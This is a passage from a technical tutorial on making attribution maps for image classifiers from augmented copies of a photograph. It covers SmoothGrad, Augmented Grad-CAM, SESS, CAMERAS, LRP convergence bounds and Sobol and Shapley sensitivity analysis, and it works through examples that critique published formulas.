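The last equality holds because $gh$ runs through the whole group as $g$ does. The argument fails with only six versions, because a mirror image followed by a quarter turn is a diagonal flip, which is not one of the six. It also fails for random rotations of up to 30 degrees, because two rotations of 20 degrees make one of 40, which is outside that range.

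This equivariance comes from the averaging and holds for every classifier, so it is not evidence that a given classifier treats the copies alike.

### Gradients and the transpose

With gradients there is another way to return to the original frame. Write a transformation as a matrix $T$ acting on the pixel values. Changing pixel $x_j$ changes every pixel of the copy that depends on it, so the chain rule gives

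$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_j} f(Tx) = \sum_i T_{ij}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial y_i}\bigg|_{y=Tx}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \nabla_x\, f(Tx) = T^T\,(\nabla f)(Tx).$$

If a transformation $T$ only rearranges pixels, as a flip, a quarter turn or a wrapped shift by whole pixels does, then $T^T = T^{-1}$, so the chain rule gives the same result as moving the map back.

For scaled copies, taking the gradient with respect to the original image gives a different result from taking it at the copy and resizing the map back. Suppose we enlarge a row of two pixels $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(x_1, x_1, x_2, x_2)$, and the gradient at the enlarged copy is $(g_1, g_2, g_3, g_4)$. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the original row is $(g_1 + g_2,\; g_3 + g_4)$, because each original pixel sets the value of two enlarged ones. Shrinking the map back by averaging gives half of that. If we double both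 sides of an image, the two results differ by a factor of four. This factor would leave the pattern unchanged if every copy had the same size, but when sizes vary it changes each copy's weight in the average.

Colour changes also need care, because multiplying the brightness by $b$ makes $T = bI$, and the chain rule then multiplies the gradient by $b$. Kharyuk and colleagues used values of $b$ from 0.1 to 2.5. Over that range, the brightest copy would count 25 times as much as the darkest if their gradients were equal before this scaling. When a shift pushes a pixel out of the frame, the chain rule gives that pixel a gradient of zero, while the mask leaves that copy out of the pixel's average.

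Which version to use depends on what we want to explain. Since

$$\nabla_x\left[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m f(T_i x)\right] = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m T_i^T\,(\nabla f)(T_i x),$$

the transposed average is the exact gradient of the average output. It is the right choice for a system that averages its predictions over augmented copies. Moving the maps back and masking them is better for finding where the evidence was whenever it was visible.

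Neither average necessarily describes the prediction for the original photograph. *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* (2026) reports that the usual assumption that a model's average prediction over augmented copies is close to its prediction for the original fails systematically on small images of tissue, skin lesions and blood cells.

### SmoothGrad

In SmoothGrad, the copies differ from the original only by random noise. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, started from the observation that gradient maps look speckled. They moved from one photograph to a version of it with noise so faint that a person could not see the difference, and followed the derivative of the class score for a single pixel along the way. The network classified every image on the path correctly, yet the derivative fluctuated sharply. Their remedy is to average the gradients $M_c$ of the class score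 over $n$ noisy copies:

$$\hat M_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

The maps don't need to be aligned before averaging, because adding noise doesn't move the image content and the derivative of $x + \varepsilon_i$ with respect to $x$ is the identity. Their average therefore estimates the gradient of a blurred version of the score, $\mathbb{E}[S_c(x + \varepsilon)]$.

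In the rippled function from the last section, the dog's contribution was $3d + 0.01\sin(1000d)$, which has a misleading slope of 8.6 at $d = 1$. If noise makes $d$ vary around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.003, averaging multiplies the ripple's part of the slope by $e^{-4.5}$, and the average slope is 3.06.

*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, repeats an earlier conclusion that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient of the prediction function. This is compatible with the formula if the conclusion refers to the classifier itself, whose gradient SmoothGrad leaves unchanged. The smooth map is the gradient of the blurred function, which may behave differently from the classifier when the classifier's decisions depend on fine detail.

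Smilkov and colleagues found that a noise level of 10–20% of the range of pixel values balanced sharpness against preserving the picture's structure, though the best level varied by picture. They saw little change beyond 50 copies, which is consistent with averaging shrinking independent fluctuations to 14% of their size with 50 copies and only to 10% with 100. With no ground truth to score against, they compared maps by eye on a random sample of 200 images and judged SmoothGrad's more coherent than those of the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. They acknowledged that the speckles might accurately reflect what the network does. If so, a smoother map may look better to a person but omit some of that information.

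The order of operations matters too. If a pixel's gradient is $+1$ in half of the copies and $-1$ in the other half, averaging gives 0, but taking magnitudes first gives 1. Squaring first has a similar effect, because

$$\mathbb{E}[g^2] = (\mathbb{E}[g])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(g),$$

so the fluctuations stay in the map however many copies we add. For colour copies there is a case for magnitudes all the same. Smilkov and colleagues point out that a dark ball on a bright background and a white ball on a dark one can produce gradients of opposite sign, although the ball is the evidence in both.

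VarGrad, which the same review discusses alongside SmoothGrad, computes only the variance of the gradients across the noisy copies, so its map does not measure importance. If the score is $4d$, the gradient is 4 everywhere and the variance is zero, even though $d$ determines the whole score.

### Augmented Grad-CAM

Many attribution maps have a different defect, which is that they are coarse. Grad-CAM works with the activation maps $a^k$ of the last convolutional layer, each of which records where in the picture one learned feature appears. It averages the derivative of the class score over all positions of each map to get a weight $\alpha^k$, and then computes

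$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^k a^k\Big),$$

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. In a ResNet these maps have 7 × 7 positions for a picture of 224 × 224 pixels, so each value stands for a block of 32 × 32 pixels. Software usually stretches the result to full size by interpolation, which adds no information.

In 2020, Morbidelli, Carrera and colleagues, in *Augmented Grad-CAM*, used augmented copies to recover the missing detail. When the dog moves by ten pixels, its ear falls differently across the blocks, so each copy samples the same scene on a different grid. They assume that a single detailed map $h$ lies behind all the coarse maps $g_l$, and look for the $h$ that reproduces them best:

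$$\min_h\; \frac{1}{2}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \lVert D A_l h - g_l \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, \mathrm{TV}(h) + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert h \rVert_2^2.$$

Here $A_l$ applies the $l$-th rotation and shift, and $D$ shrinks the map to the coarse size. The *total variation* $\mathrm{TV}(h)$ is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels, and keeping this sum small favours flat regions with sharp edges. The last term keeps the optimisation stable.

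A row of four pixels shows why this can do better than averaging. Let the true map be $(0, 1, 1, 0)$, and let each coarse value be the mean of two neighbours. The original gives $(0.5, 0.5)$. After a wrapped shift by one pixel, one block holds the two middle pixels and the other holds the two ends, so the coarse values are 1 and 0. Stretching both maps, aligning them and averaging gives $(0.25, 0.75, 0.75, 0.25)$, a blurred version of the true map. Solving for the four pixels instead gives $(a,\; 1-a,\; 1+a,\; -a)$, which reproduces both coarse maps exactly for any $a$. For small $a$ the total variation is $2 + 2|a|$, so minimizing it gives $a = 0$, which is the true map.

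Morbidelli and colleagues tested the method on the ImageNet localisation task with VGG-16, an older convolutional network. They made 99 copies of each picture, rotated by up to 30 degrees and shifted by up to 10 pixels, and added the original. From each final map they kept the pixels above 15% of the maximum and drew a box around the largest connected area. The error is the share of pictures for which the predicted label and box did not match the true ones:

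| Map | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| Single Grad-CAM | 59.1% | 49.7% |
| Average of aligned maps | 59.6% | 50.3% |
| Maximum of aligned maps | 58.2% | 48.6% |
| Super-resolution | 57.3% | 47.5% |

The plain average did slightly worse than a single map. Blurring may be the reason, since it pushes more pixels above the threshold and so enlarges the box. In the four-pixel example, all four pixels of the average exceed 15% of the maximum, although the object covers only two.

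Super-resolution lowers the top-1 error by less than two percentage points. This error measures how well a map outlines the object. If a classifier recognised dogs by the lawn around them, a perfectly faithful map would highlight the lawn rather than the dog and score badly.

The assumption of a single map $h$ is also a strong one. Morbidelli and colleagues argue that the coarse maps are informative because the network is not perfectly invariant, so rotating the image does not just rotate the map. Differences that come from the sampling grid carry detail about $h$. But if the classifier relies on the muzzle in one copy and on the lawn in another, there is no single $h$ to recover, and the optimisation produces a compromise.

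### SESS and CAMERAS

Two later methods vary the size of the object instead of its angle. *SESS* (Tursun, Denman and colleagues, 2022) enlarges the picture in up to twelve steps, from 224 pixels on the shorter side to 928, and takes crops from each version with a sliding 224-pixel window. The classifier scores every crop for the chosen class, and SESS discards a set share of the lowest-scoring ones. For one example picture, discarding 99% of the 303 crops left four. SESS then runs any attribution method on the remaining crops, scales each map to run from 0 to 1, puts it back in its place, multiplies it by the crop's class score, and averages the results. A final blur can remove the seams where crops meet.

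Most windows on an enlarged photograph of our dog would show only lawn or a patch of fur, so they are poor neighbours by the label test. The class score reduces their influence, but it also makes the map one-sided, because the classifier under study determines which windows to explain.

SESS's averaging step can overstate a pixel's importance. It averages only the values above zero at each pixel, to ignore windows that did not contain the pixel. But Grad-CAM also gives zero to pixels it treats as irrelevant inside a window, so the average leaves those zeros out too. Suppose ten windows with equal class scores contain a patch of grass, and only one window's map gives the patch a positive value, 0.9. The patch ends up with 0.9, as it would if all ten maps had given it that value. With a mask recording which windows contained each pixel, the average would include the nine zeros and come to 0.09.

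Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2021), in *CAMERAS*, enlarge the whole picture in seven steps to about 1,000 × 1,000 pixels, so that the last layer's maps have more positions. They stretch the activation maps and their gradients to the original size and average the two separately over the steps. The final map is

$$\Psi = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \bar W_k \odot \bar A_k\Big),$$

scaled to run from 0 to 1, where $\bar A_k$ is the average activation map, $\bar W_k$ the average gradient, and $\odot$ multiplies them pixel by pixel. Multiplying averages is different from averaging products. If a region has activation 1 and gradient 0 in one copy, and activation 0 and gradient 1 in another, neither copy attributes anything to it, but the product of the averages is 0.25.

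Jalwana and colleagues argue that their map must be at least as accurate as one made at the original size, because interpolation degrades larger activation maps less. This argument holds only if the underlying map is the same at every size, but an object four times its usual size may well activate different features. CAMERAS also skips any size at which the predicted label changes, which removes the clearest evidence that the map depends on size.

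Both papers report the *pointing game*, in which a map scores a hit if its highest value lies on an object of the right class. They quote the same results for Grad-CAM, so we can set them side by side:

| Method | VOC, VGG-16 | VOC, ResNet-50 | COCO, VGG-16 | COCO, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single Grad-CAM | 86.6% | 90.4% | 54.2% | 57.3% |
| Grad-CAM with SESS | 90.4% | 93.0% | 62.0% | 67.0% |
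| CAMERAS | 86.2% | 94.2% | 55.4% | 69.9% |

The photographs in VOC and COCO often show several objects, many of them small. Enlargement should help most on such images, and the gains on COCO are indeed larger. CAMERAS did best on ResNet-50 but barely changed the results on VGG-16.

Deletion and insertion scores, which come closer to measuring faithfulness, changed much less. On 5,000 ImageNet pictures with ResNet-50, SESS improved Grad-CAM's insertion score from 68.1 to 68.6 and its deletion score from 12.1 to 11.3. For Guided Backprop, the insertion score rose from 47.8 to 53.0, but the deletion score worsened from 11.0 to 12.0. With twelve sizes and no discarding, SESS increased the time for a Grad-CAM explanation from 0.03 to 3.96 seconds.

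These scores are a poor basis for choosing a method for a current model. They date from 2020 to 2022, the networks tested are even older, and none of the three experiments included a vision transformer.

### How many copies the average needs

Binder and colleagues included a transformer in a more recent experiment, but they measured how quickly the average map stabilises, not how well it locates objects. They made the copies by changing the image's colours or adding noise.

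Suppose the attribution of one pixel always lies in a range of width $R$, and we average it over $m$ independently drawn copies. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that this average is off by $t$ or more from the average over all possible copies:

$$P(\text{error} \ge t) \le 2\exp\left(-\frac{2t^2 m}{R^2}\right).$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solving for $t$ or for $m$ gives

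$$t = R\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}, \qquad m = \frac{R^2}{2t^2}\,\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

The error bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$, so halving it takes four times as many copies. This rate is the same for every attribution method with a bounded range, but $R$ differs between methods.

The range that Binder and colleagues derive for gradients grows with the size of the network's weights. Their main result is that the range for LRP-$\beta$, one form of layer-wise relevance propagation, does not. LRP-$\beta$ starts with a relevance of 1 at the output and passes it backwards. Each unit splits its relevance among its inputs. The inputs that raised the unit's value receive a total of $1+\beta$ times its relevance, and those that lowered it receive a total of $-\beta$ times its relevance. Each total is divided in proportion to the inputs' contributions. For a unit with a relevance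 of 1 and contributions of 3, 1 and −2, the shares are 0.75, 0.25 and 0 when $\beta = 0$, and 1.5, 0.5 and −1 when $\beta = 1$.

With $\beta = 0$ nothing is ever negative and the total never exceeds 1, so every pixel's relevance lies between 0 and 1 and $R = 1$. For an error of 0.05 and a failure probability of 0.05,

$$m = \frac{1}{2 \times 0.05^2}\,\ln\frac{2}{0.05} = 200 \times 3.689 \approx 737.8,$$

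so 738 copies are enough. With $\beta = 1$ the bound on the range is $3 \times 4^{n-1}$ for a network of $n$ layers. That is 786,432 for ten layers, and the formula then demands more than $10^{14}$ copies.

Even 738 copies guarantee very little about a single pixel. A total relevance of at most 1, spread over $224 \times 224 = 50{,}176$ pixels, averages at most 0.00002 per pixel, and an error of 0.05 is 2,500 times that bound. A map of all zeros, which requires no computation, would be wrong by more than 0.05 at no more than 19 pixels. Reducing the guaranteed error to 0.00002 would take about 4.6 billion copies. The guarantee from 738 copies also applies only to one pixel chosen beforehand. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.05 at all 50,176 pixels at once, by dividing the failure probability among them, takes 2,903 copies.

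The same calculation is more useful for regions. The relevance of the whole muzzle, for example, also lies between 0 and 1. If its average over 738 colour copies is 0.4, we can be 95% confident that the true average is between 0.35 and 0.45, provided we outlined the muzzle before looking at the maps. For single pixels, it is better to measure how much the relevance varies across copies than to assume the worst case. If a pixel's standard deviation equals its mean, averaging over 100 copies gives a standard error of 10% of the mean.

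Binder and colleagues took 1,000 ImageNet photographs and drew two separate sets of 25, 50 or 100 augmented copies of each. They averaged the maps within each set and measured the distance between the two averages. This distance should shrink as the averages converge. The table gives the median distance for squared gradients divided by the median distance for LRP, with 100 colour-augmented copies per set, so values above 1 favour LRP. LRP-$\gamma$ is a related rule that approaches LRP-$\beta$ with $\beta = 0$ as $\gamma$ grows.

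| Network | β = 0, raw maps | β = 0, equal length | γ = 100, raw maps | γ = 100, equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-V2-S | 7,671 | 4.0 | 4,501 | 3.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 1,796 | 3.0 | 983 | 2.0 |
| Swin-V2-Tiny (transformer) | 78,109 | 5.1 | 3,179 | 0.3 |

The very large ratios for raw maps mostly reflect the scale of the values. Multiplying every gradient by a thousand would multiply its distances by a thousand without changing the displayed map. Scaling both averages to the same length removes this effect and reduces the advantage of LRP to a factor of 3 to 5 for $\beta = 0$. For LRP-$\gamma$, the advantage reverses on the transformer, and the ratio of 2.0 on ResNet-50 is doubtful because the paired statistical test did not favour LRP there. Binder and colleagues see signs of outlying images with large distances at this value of $\gamma$.

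On ResNet-50, the raw ratio for $\beta = 0$ grew from 1,247 with 25 copies to 1,796 with 100. It would have stayed constant if both methods had followed the $1/\sqrt{m}$ rate equally closely. The ratio was nearly constant (819 and 835) when the gradient was multiplied by the input instead of squared. A few copies with extremely large squared gradients could explain the difference.

Fast convergence is convenient but, like stability, it is not evidence of faithfulness. Binder and colleagues decline to say which attribution method is better overall. They link LRP's independence from the size of the weights to an earlier finding that its maps change little when one randomises a network's weights, starting from the output.

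### Showing the spread

Averaging removes artifacts that vary haphazardly from copy to copy, such as speckles in a gradient, block edges in a Grad-CAM map or the borders of a crop. It doesn't remove errors that appear in every copy's map, such as those caused by Guided Backprop's weak dependence on the classifier.

Averaging also removes differences we would want to know about. Suppose the classifier relies entirely on the muzzle in 60 copies and entirely on the lawn in the other 40. The average gives the muzzle 0.6 and the lawn 0.4, exactly as it would for a classifier that used both in those proportions in every copy. According to *COSE*, the map should change whenever a transformation changes the model's output, and an average hides such changes.

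The standard deviation separates these two classifiers. It is about 0.49 for both regions in the first case and zero in the second. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* computes the variance at each pixel beside the mean, and the same should be routine for attribution maps:

$$s(p)^2 = \frac{\sum_i M_i(p)\,\big([T_i^{-1}A_i](p) - \bar A(p)\big)^2}{\sum_i M_i(p)}.$$

We should display $s(p)$ rather than the standard error, which is $s(p)$ divided by the square root of the number of copies. The standard error measures how precisely we know the mean, so it shrinks towards zero as we add copies, even if the classifier keeps switching between muzzle and lawn. A third panel should show how many copies contained each pixel, since the mean near the edge may be an average of only a few copies.

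A spread as large as 0.49 can come from noise in the method or from the classifier switching evidence. To tell them apart, we can add up each copy's attribution over the muzzle and over the lawn, and plot the two totals against the transformation parameters we stored. If the lawn's total is high in every copy with green grass and drops once the hue has shifted far enough, the classifier has switched evidence. If the totals scatter with no relation to any parameter, we can repeat the attribution on a few copies after adding noise too faint to see. If this noise alone makes the totals vary just as much, that points to an unstable gradient.

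## Measuring internal features over augmented copies

If a classifier relies on the muzzle in some copies of the dog photograph and on the lawn in others, its internal features should differ between the two groups. We can record those features without running an attribution method. A *unit* is one learned feature detector, which produces one activation map in a convolutional layer or one number of the feature vector in the last hidden layer. Running the classifier once on a copy gives the activations of every unit, so measuring more units takes no extra runs.

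### Ranking units over noisy copies

Lengerich, Konam and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks via Input Resampling*, looked for the units that matter most for one prediction. Earlier rankings used a single input, which made them sensitive to noise, so they measured each unit over a whole neighbourhood:

1. Make 50 copies of the picture by multiplying every pixel by its own random factor, drawn from $1 + \mathcal{N}(0, 0.1)$.
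2. Run the network on each copy $i$, and record its output $o_i$ and the activation $z_i$ of each unit.
3. Rank the units in each layer by one of two measures.
4. For each of the top five, trace the activation back through the layers with a deconvolutional network to find the patch of the picture behind it.

The first measure, *activation-output correlation*, is the size of the correlation between a unit's activation and the network's output:

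$$I = \left|\frac{\sum_i (z_i - \bar z)(o_i - \bar o)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (z_i - \bar z)^2 \,\sum_i (o_i - \bar o)^2}}\right|.$$

The second, *activation precision*, is one divided by the variance of $z_i$, averaged over the positions of the activation map. It excludes units whose activation is below a threshold, because a unit that never responds has zero variance and would otherwise count as perfectly precise. The printed formula omits the divisions by the number of copies, so its denominator is not a variance. For a unit with activation 1 on all 50 copies, the printed denominator is $50 - 2{,}500 = -2{,}450$, although the variance is 0.

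The correlation picks out units whose activity rises or falls with the output, and the precision picks out active units that stay steady. Lengerich and colleagues interpret the first as influence on the output and the second as a sign of features that generalise. Both interpretations need caution. Two units may respond to the same muzzle, and both will then correlate with the dog score even if only one contributes to it. With only 50 copies, high correlations can also arise by chance. Some layers of VGG-16, the network they used, have 512 units. If those units were independent of each other and unrelated to the output, the largest of the 512 correlations would still typically be about 0.44. And if the network gives exactly the same output for every copy, as they say a perfect model would, the correlation is undefined.

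Precision depends on the scale of the activations. In a network with ReLU layers, halving a unit's activation and doubling its outgoing weights leaves the network's outputs unchanged but quadruples the unit's precision.

The experiment used a classifier trained to tell pictures with people from pictures without. For five test pictures, Lengerich and colleagues checked by hand whether the chosen patches, 35 per picture, showed part of the person. Of the patches chosen by precision, 96% did, compared with 93% of those chosen by correlation, a difference of about five patches in 175. They also trained a small second network to classify the patches. It was 94% accurate on patches chosen by precision and 70.5% accurate on those chosen by correlation. When they used the top 20 units per layer instead of the top five, accuracy was higher for correlation, at 93.1%, than for precision, at 90.1%.

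The highest accuracy with 20 units, 94.8%, came from a baseline that ranks units by the variance of their weights. That ranking does not use the image, so it selects the same units for every image. Good patches are therefore weak evidence that a measure has found the units responsible for a particular prediction.

Noisy copies also differ from augmented ones in how the image changes. If 0.1 is the standard deviation of the noise, a typical pixel changes by about 10%, but each changes independently, so the average brightness of a block of 32 × 32 equally bright pixels changes by only about 0.3%. A unit that responds to a broad patch of green will hardly react, so its precision will be high. Changing the brightness or hue alters all the pixels together and could reveal that the same unit is very sensitive to light or colour. Noise also leaves every object in place, so it cannot be used to test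 whether a unit responds to the muzzle only in one part of the frame.

### Splitting the variance among augmentations

Kharyuk and colleagues varied the pictures with named augmentations and calculated how much of a unit's variance each augmentation accounts for. Write $z(c_1, \dots, c_d)$ for an activation that depends on the settings of $d$ augmentations. If the settings are independent, two *Sobol indices* describe the role of augmentation $i$:

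$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[z \mid c_i]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(z)}, \qquad S_i^T = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[z \mid c_{-i}]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(z)},$$

where $c_{-i}$ stands for the settings of all the other augmentations. The first-order index $S_i$ is the share of the variance that augmentation $i$ explains alone. The total index $S_i^T$ adds every interaction in which it takes part.

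Suppose we make four equally likely copies of the dog photograph by darkening it or not and removing its colour or not, and one unit has these activations:

| | Colour | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|
| Normal brightness | 20 | 6 |
| Darkened | 4 | 2 |

The mean is 8 and the variance is $(144 + 4 + 16 + 36)/4 = 50$. Averaging over colour gives 13 at normal brightness and 3 when darkened. The variance of these two averages is 25, so brightness has a first-order index of $25/50 = 0.50$. Averaging over brightness gives 12 in colour and 4 in greyscale. The variance of these averages is 16, so greyscale has a first-order index of 0.32. The remaining 0.18 is the interaction, because removing the colour lowers the activation by 14 at normal brightness but only by 2 when the image is darkened. The total indices are $0.50 + 0.18 = 0.68$ for brightness and $0.32 + 0.18 = 0.50$ for greyscale. They add up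 to more than 1 because both include the interaction.

*Shapley values* divide the interaction instead of counting it twice. Let $C(A)$ be the average variance that remains when only the augmentations in the set $A$ vary and we hold the others fixed. With $D$ the set of all $d$ augmentations, the Shapley value of augmentation $i$ is

$$v_i = \sum_{A \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|A|!\,(d - |A| - 1)!}{d!}\,\Big[C(A \cup \{i\}) - C(A)\Big].$$

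This is the variance that $i$ adds, averaged over all the orders in which we could let the augmentations start to vary. In the example, letting only brightness vary gives a variance of 64 in colour and 4 in greyscale, so $C = 34$ for brightness alone. For greyscale alone, the variances are 49 and 1, and $C = 25$. With both varying, $C = 50$. Hence

$$v_{\text{brightness}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(34 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(50 - 25) = 29.5, \qquad v_{\text{greyscale}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(25 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(50 - 34) = 20.5.$$

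As shares of the variance these are 0.59 and 0.41, which add up to 1.

The shares depend on the distribution of the copies as well as on the unit. If we darken only one copy in ten, the first-order index of brightness drops from 0.50 to 0.17 and that of greyscale rises from 0.32 to 0.77, although all four activations are unchanged. The shares also don't show the size or direction of an effect. Dividing every activation by a thousand or reversing the sign of every change would leave them the same. Kharyuk and colleagues therefore also examined the variance itself and the standard deviation relative to the mean. They found no link between these quantities and the units most sensitive to a single augmentation.

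The Sobol indices are computed from copies that underwent every augmentation in a set, while the Shapley values are computed from copies produced by the sampling scheme that can skip some. A difference between a Sobol map and a Shapley map may therefore come from the copies rather than the formulas.

### Sensitivity inside three networks

Kharyuk and colleagues applied this analysis to AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18, in layers from near the input to the class scores. All three networks were strongly sensitive to removing colour and changing hue, and erasing a rectangle of the image also had severe effects. The order of the augmentations had a low first-order index but a high total index, so it mattered mainly through its interactions with other variables.

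On average, the share due to the augmentations shrank towards the output, while the share due to the picture's class grew. But some deep units remained sensitive to simple augmentations such as brightness or blur, and the sensitivity sometimes increased with depth. In one of ResNet18's later layers, for example, one unit's sensitivity map clearly showed the elliptical area that the augmentation had blurred.

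Mirroring the images hardly affected accuracy but produced structured patterns of sensitivity in the Shapley values. The networks may process mirrored images differently but reach the same answer. The patterns could also arise only because mirroring moves the activations, since the indices describe each position of an activation map separately. Suppose a unit's activations along a row are $(0, 3, 0, 0)$, and mirroring the image turns them into $(0, 0, 3, 0)$. Two positions vary between 0 and 3, and the flip explains all of that variance, although the unit has detected the same feature equally strongly in both images. The positive correlations that Kharyuk and colleagues found between the sensitivities to flips, shifts and rotations are consistent with this second explanation. To separate movement from a change in the response, we can move each activation map back to the original frame, or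 average it over all positions, before computing the variance.

To test whether the indices reflected anything the networks use, they multiplied the activations by their sensitivity values, or scaled only the most sensitive activations up or down. They measured accuracy under many such changes, once on ordinary pictures and once on augmented ones, and correlated the two lists of accuracies. If a sensitivity map for blur marks what blur affects, changes guided by that map should affect blurred and ordinary pictures differently, and the correlation should be low. The maps did best on this test for blur, greyscale, erasing and hue, with Shapley values or first-order indices, but not on every network. With ResNet18 and Shapley values, for instance, all the correlations for greyscale were close to 1. For mirror images, the correlations were close to 1 on all three networks.

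### One photograph or the whole of ImageNet

The analysis treats the augmentation settings, the image's class, and whether the image comes from the training or validation set as random variables, so the Sobol and Shapley results do not explain the prediction for any single photograph. For AlexNet and the smaller set of augmentations, the Sobol indices are computed from 2,359,296 samples spread over ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

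Pooling pictures across classes can make a strong effect look weak. Suppose the unit in the table behaves the same way for every picture, except that its average level differs between classes with a variance of 150. The total variance is then 200, and the first-order index of brightness falls from 0.50 to 0.125. This may also explain some of the decline with depth. If deeper units separate the classes more strongly, the augmentations' share of the variance must shrink even where their absolute effect does not.

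Pooling can also cancel an effect altogether. If brightening raises a unit's activation by 5 for dogs and lowers it by 5 for cars, the average effect over equal numbers of dog and car photographs is zero. The first-order index for brightness is also zero, even though brightness may explain all of the unit's variance for our dog photograph. The total index would detect this interaction, but it would not show which photographs raise the activation when brightened and which lower it.

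The results for single classes need a similar warning. The last layer has one unit for each class, so Kharyuk and colleagues could list the classes whose scores were most sensitive to each augmentation. On AlexNet, the first-order indices for erasing were highest for "screen", "television" and "monitor". The index for "television" measures how much the television score changes when rectangles are erased from pictures of every kind, not how well the network recognises a damaged picture of a television. A likely explanation, close to the one they give, is that a blank rectangle resembles a screen.

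They supported this list with another damage experiment. They fed AlexNet pictures with erased rectangles, took the 10% of activations most sensitive to erasing, multiplied them by 1.5, and compared the network's top five predictions with the five listed classes. The *Jaccard index*, the number of classes in both sets divided by the number in either, averaged 0.137. Two random sets of five classes out of 1,000 would average about 0.003, and most of the other combinations of network and augmentation scored near that. The clearest exceptions were contrast (0.089) and hue (0.047) on ResNet18. Some lists are hard to interpret. On VGG11, "cliff dwelling" came first for five different augmentations, including mirror images and a local blur.

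We can adapt the method to one photograph by dropping the class and training-or-validation variables and varying only the augmentations. The sampling scheme for the Sobol indices needs $N(2d + 2)$ runs for $d$ variables, where $N$ is the number of base samples. With five augmentations and their order as a sixth variable, $N = 1{,}024$ requires 14,336 runs, which is feasible for one picture. The result would show which augmentations affect which units for the dog photograph, but not whether those units respond to the dog or to the lawn.

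### Hiding regions to locate the change

Valois and colleagues get around this by hiding parts of the picture. Their method, Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Deep Feature Augmentation Subspace (OSA-DAS), extends plain occlusion, which hides one region at a time and records the drop in the class score. They object that a picture with a black square is unlike the pictures the network trained on, so a drop may come from the strangeness of the square and not from the loss of what it covers. OSA-DAS therefore compares two whole sets of augmented pictures, one with the region visible and one with it hidden:

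1. Make 32 augmented copies of the picture, run the network on each, and scale every feature vector to length one.
2. Find the main directions along which these vectors lie. The space they span is the *reference subspace*.
3. Hide a region of the original picture by setting its pixels to zero.
4. Apply the same 32 augmentations to the picture with the hidden region, and find the main directions of the new feature vectors. They span the *occluded subspace*.
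5. Measure the difference $r$ between the two subspaces.
6. Add $r$ to every pixel of the hidden region in the attribution map.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 for the other regions, and divide the finished map by its sum.

OSA-DAS augments the image after masking it, so the black square turns and shifts with the rest of the image. Because both sets undergo the same augmentations, OSA-DAS attributes the difference between their subspaces to the masked region.

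Steps 2 and 4 use principal component analysis without the usual subtraction of the mean. The directions are the eigenvectors of $\sum_j v_j v_j^T$ with the largest eigenvalues, where $v_j$ is the feature vector of the $j$-th copy. Subtracting the mean can hide a difference between two sets of copies. Suppose two copies of the full picture have feature vectors proportional to $(1, 0, 0.1)$ and $(1, 0, -0.1)$, and hiding the dog's head changes these to $(0, 1, 0.1)$ and $(0, 1, -0.1)$. After subtracting the mean, each set varies only along the third axis, so the two subspaces are identical and the head seems irrelevant. Without the subtraction, the main direction is the first axis for the full picture and the second axis for the copies with the head hidden, so the two directions are at right angles.

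### Canonical angles

Two $d$-dimensional subspaces form $d$ *canonical angles*, which generalize the angle between two lines. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between directions perpendicular to those already chosen. If the columns of $V$ and $V_M$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, the cosines of the angles are the singular values $\sigma_i$ of $V^T V_M$.

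Two planes in three-dimensional space that meet at 60 degrees share a line, so their first canonical angle is 0 degrees and their second is 60 degrees. The cosines of these angles are 1 and 0.5.

Equation 2 of the paper defines the difference as

$$r(M) = 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{n_c} \sigma_i^2,$$

where $n_c$ is the number of angles used. The formula doesn't divide the sum by $n_c$, and the derivation in the appendix repeats the undivided sum. For the two planes it gives $1 - 1.25 = -0.25$, and for two identical planes it gives $-1$, although the difference should be zero. Similar measures elsewhere use an average. *Learning Commute-Time-Preserving World Models for Planning* (2026) divides the sum of the cosines by their number, so that identical subspaces get a similarity of 1 and perpendicular ones 0, and *Discriminative Singular Spectrum Classifier with Applications on Bioacoustic Signal Recognition*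 (2021) averages over the angles too. Doing the same with the squared cosines gives

$$\bar r(M) = 1 - \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i=1}^{n_c} \sigma_i^2,$$

which is 0.375 for the planes at 60 degrees and 0 for identical ones.

The missing division can reverse the map, not just rescale it. The two formulas are related by $r = 1 - n_c + n_c\,\bar r$. Take two angles ($n_c = 2$) and two regions of equal size that don't overlap, with $\bar r = 0.35$ for the dog's head and 0.05 for a patch of sky. The printed formula gives $-0.3$ for the head and $-0.9$ for the sky. Dividing by their sum, $-1.2$, gives 0.25 for the head and 0.75 for the sky. Valois and colleagues' code probably doesn't do this, since their maps score reasonably well, and they also describe the last step as scaling the map to lie between 0 and 1. The average is the safer choice for a reimplementation.

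A second problem remains after that correction. The method adds up $r$ over all the masks that cover a pixel without dividing by their number, so a pixel under ten masks tends to get a higher score than a pixel under five. Valois and colleagues place the masks at random, with more where the gradient is large, and discard those that overlap too much. With 256 masks of 64 × 64 pixels on a picture of 224 × 224, a pixel still lies under about 20 masks on average. If hiding any region changed the features equally, the map would show only where the masks were, and so would partly reproduce the gradient. Dividing each pixel's total by its number of masks would prevent this.

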